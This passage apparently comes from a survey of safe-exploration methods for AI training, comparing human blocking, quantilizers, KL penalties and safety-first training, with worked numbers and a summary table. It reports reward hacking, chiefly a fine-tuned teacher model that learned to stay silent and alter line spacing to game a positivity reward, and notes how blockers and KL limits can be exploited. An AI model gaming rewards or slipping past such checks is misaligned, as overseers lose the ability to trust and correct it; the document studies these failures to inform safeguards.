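All of these systems need a person's constant attention. *UniIntervene++* proposes to reduce that need by training a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as the last resort. Because this agent learns alongside the policy, it may adapt to new behaviour better than a fixed blocker would, but it must still recognise dangers that neither it nor the policy has encountered before.

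### Staying near the demonstrator

Blocking a dangerous action requires someone to recognise it. A quantilizer, which Taylor described in 2016, limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. It ranks the demonstrator's actions by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the demonstrator's probability, and samples from them in proportion to how often the demonstrator would choose each one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the demonstrator, so expected harm is also at most 1/q times the demonstrator's.

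For the three moves, with a disaster that the demonstrator causes once in 10,000 choices, this gives:

| q | Probabilities of A, B, C | Games won | Disasters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the demonstrator) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 54.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 59% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 65% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 |

The limit holds even if the reward is badly wrong, because it covers the worst case, where every disastrous action is among those with the highest reward. But it is useful only if the demonstrator causes disasters so rarely that a multiple of that rate is still acceptable.

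Quantilizers are much less attractive for long tasks. If the learner selects separately at every step, the possible increases in harm multiply, so two steps at q = 0.1 allow a hundredfold increase. To keep the increase to tenfold, the learner has to select among whole plans. The clone in the earlier twenty-step task succeeded about once in 87 attempts, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would succeed 11.5% of the time. To succeed every time, it would need q = 1/87, and a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could then happen as often as once in 115 episodes. A quantilizer also never uses a plan that the demonstrator has no chance of using.

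Developers of language models usually use a KL penalty instead, which limits harm much less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, an action's probability can grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This follows from the formula for the best policy, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also derives.

Suppose that a disastrous action has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and mistakenly earns a reward of 1. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy takes that action 69% of the time if everything else earns 0, and 1.5% of the time if everything else earns 0.5. If everything else also earns 1, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000. A KL penalty thus protects well against disasters that the reward does not favour, but its protection can be negligible against those that the reward does favour, where a safeguard is most needed. At the weight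 of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the formula sets no practical limit.

Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence does not solve the problem. The divergence is an average of logarithms, so a policy can use the whole limit to make one unlikely event much more likely. A limit of 1 nat, the unit for natural logarithms, lets the probability of a disaster rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 16%. A quantilizer with the same divergence from its base has a q of 0.37, and could raise the probability to at most 2.7 in 10,000.

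Still, some other measures of distance are worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper on the KL penalty considers total variation, which measures how much probability the policy moves from some outcomes to others. A policy allowed to move 1% of its probability could put that whole 1% on a disaster the demonstrator would never cause. A KL limit measured from the demonstrator would rule this policy out.

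### When the base policy is only a clone

In practice, developers can measure a policy's distance only from a clone of the demonstrator, which weakens the limit on that distance in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for ideal Bayesian imitators, using a policy that behaves like the demonstrator until something unprecedented happens and then does whatever maximises reward. Past data provide no evidence against this policy, because its predictions so far match those of a faithful copy.

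An ideal imitator must therefore give the policy some weight, and more if its description is shorter. If the extra rule takes 20 bits to write down, the imitator gives the policy about a millionth of the weight of the faithful copy. The learner can then switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however many steps it takes.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral. They fine-tuned a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. A blank reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With an allowance of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. It also changed the line spacing to fit in more blank replies. The first few silences used up much of the allowance, but after that the base model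 assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little of it. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than the trained policy's in 85% of comparisons when the policy was allowed 10 nats of divergence, and in 89% when it was allowed 20. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same allowance. Developers who look at the average divergence per token can miss this, because 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 per token.

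An allowance of 10 nats is roughly enough for the policy to permanently adopt a pattern that the base model produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. If they are right, the base model assigned the pattern too high a probability and the policy exploited the error. Their view is a judgement about the training data, not a count, but it seems reasonable.

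The experiment used a poorly chosen reward, and a better one would have produced a better teacher, but a safeguard that works only when the reward is good adds little safety. A stronger objection, which Cohen and colleagues concede, is that the experiment shows only part of what the theorem describes. The silent teacher settled into a simple pattern, but it did not wait for a new kind of event and then behave quite differently.

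Developers could also use a tighter limit, but the policy would improve less. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token and could not find a good setting. Once the learner discovered a rewarding strategy, a weak penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to do so kept it from learning in the first place.

Their own solution is a different kind of imitator, which keeps every still-plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder can be the probability that the learner asks a person for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator.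 With suitable settings, this holds at all times with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses.

The requests for help become rarer, since the cube of the probability of a request, summed over all time, is finite. But this condition would still hold if the probability fell as the number of steps to the power −0.4, which would mean more than 6,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a system like a language model. Cohen and colleagues accept that the limit would hold back a very capable learner, and they promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

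### Training for safety first

Developers can also try to make the base policy more careful before they train it for results, though whether this works depends on how much of the caution survives that training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model uses simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as to increase a patient's dose of medicine by an unspecified amount or to free as much disk space as possible. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

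Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first on safety and then on helpfulness. The share of the safety gains that survived is

$$\frac{\text{Safety(both stages)}-\text{Safety(helpfulness only)}}{\text{Safety(safety only)}-\text{Safety(helpfulness only)}}$$

In the experiment, the full sequence kept an average of 84% of the safety stage's advantage over helpfulness training alone at both strengths of training, with individual results between 64% and 105%. For example, the figure would be 84% if the safety stage alone scored 2.5, helpfulness training alone 1.5 and the full sequence 2.34. In the opposite order, an average of only 11% and 4% of the gains in helpfulness survived at the two strengths.

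This is encouraging, particularly because earlier studies found that a small amount of further training could undo a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. But the models were trained by direct preference optimisation on a fixed collection of attempts. They did not explore during training, so they could not discover an unsafe shortcut and be rewarded for it. Helpfulness scores in the training data were also almost unrelated to safety scores, so the second stage did little to reward less careful behaviour. A training task that a model can pass only by breaking a rule would strongly reward breaking it, as OpenAI's agents showed. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

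Models that went through both stages were safer but less helpful than those trained on helpfulness alone. Across all training methods, a gain in either safety or helpfulness came with a proportional loss in the other, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. No trained model became both very safe and very helpful, even when Plaut trained on both scores at once.

This trade-off does not seem to be inherent in the tasks. GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied attempts for the training data, scored above 2.5 on both. A model can often do well on both by looking up what it needs and then acting, or by offering the user clear options. After safety training, one model responded to the medicine request by asking for the new dose, which it had previously made up. The trained models may have failed to combine the two qualities because of the training method or a shortage of suitable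 examples.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What improvement it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The simulator is accurate where it matters | No outside harm during practice, if the simulator is isolated | Anything that depends on what the simulator gets wrong |
| Limit on expected cost | Developers can measure the harm, and it is frequent enough to estimate | In theory, average cost within the limit; in practice, near it | Strategies whose average cost is too high |
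| Human blocking | A person can see the danger in time | Nothing beyond the reliability of the person or blocker | Safe strategies that it blocks by mistake |
| Quantilizer | The demonstrator rarely does harm | At most 1/q times the demonstrator's expected harm | Anything outside the demonstrator's best fraction q |
| KL penalty | The reward does not favour rare disasters | Actions impossible under the base policy stay impossible | Rewards too small to justify moving away from the base policy |
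| Safety training first | Later training does not reward unsafe shortcuts | Nothing; in one study 84% of the gains survived | Some helpfulness |

Of the methods in the table, only the quantilizer has a guarantee that limits rare disasters in the real world without anyone having to recognise them. It does this by restricting the learner to what the demonstrator might have done anyway. The methods that leave more room for new behaviour depend on a simulator, a cost function or a person's judgement being accurate about that behaviour.

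Too little exploration can also harm a model in ways that don't show up in its training score. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language models into simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games. Models trained only to complete tasks explored narrowly and repetitively, which made them worse at later tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. Alternating this training with rewards for discovering new places and objects improved their results. The extra exploration is harmless in a simulation, but developers who limit exploration in the real world may lose some of the same benefit.

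Developers can combine the methods, but multiplying their failure rates can underestimate the risk. If a policy attempts a disaster once in 10,000 episodes and a blocker misses one attempt in 100, multiplying gives one disaster in a million episodes. The actual rate will be higher if the missed attempts earn reward, because training then makes them more common, as it did in Road Runner. A careful base policy also gives a blocker few examples of attempted disasters to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would supply examples without waiting for a real learner to attempt them.
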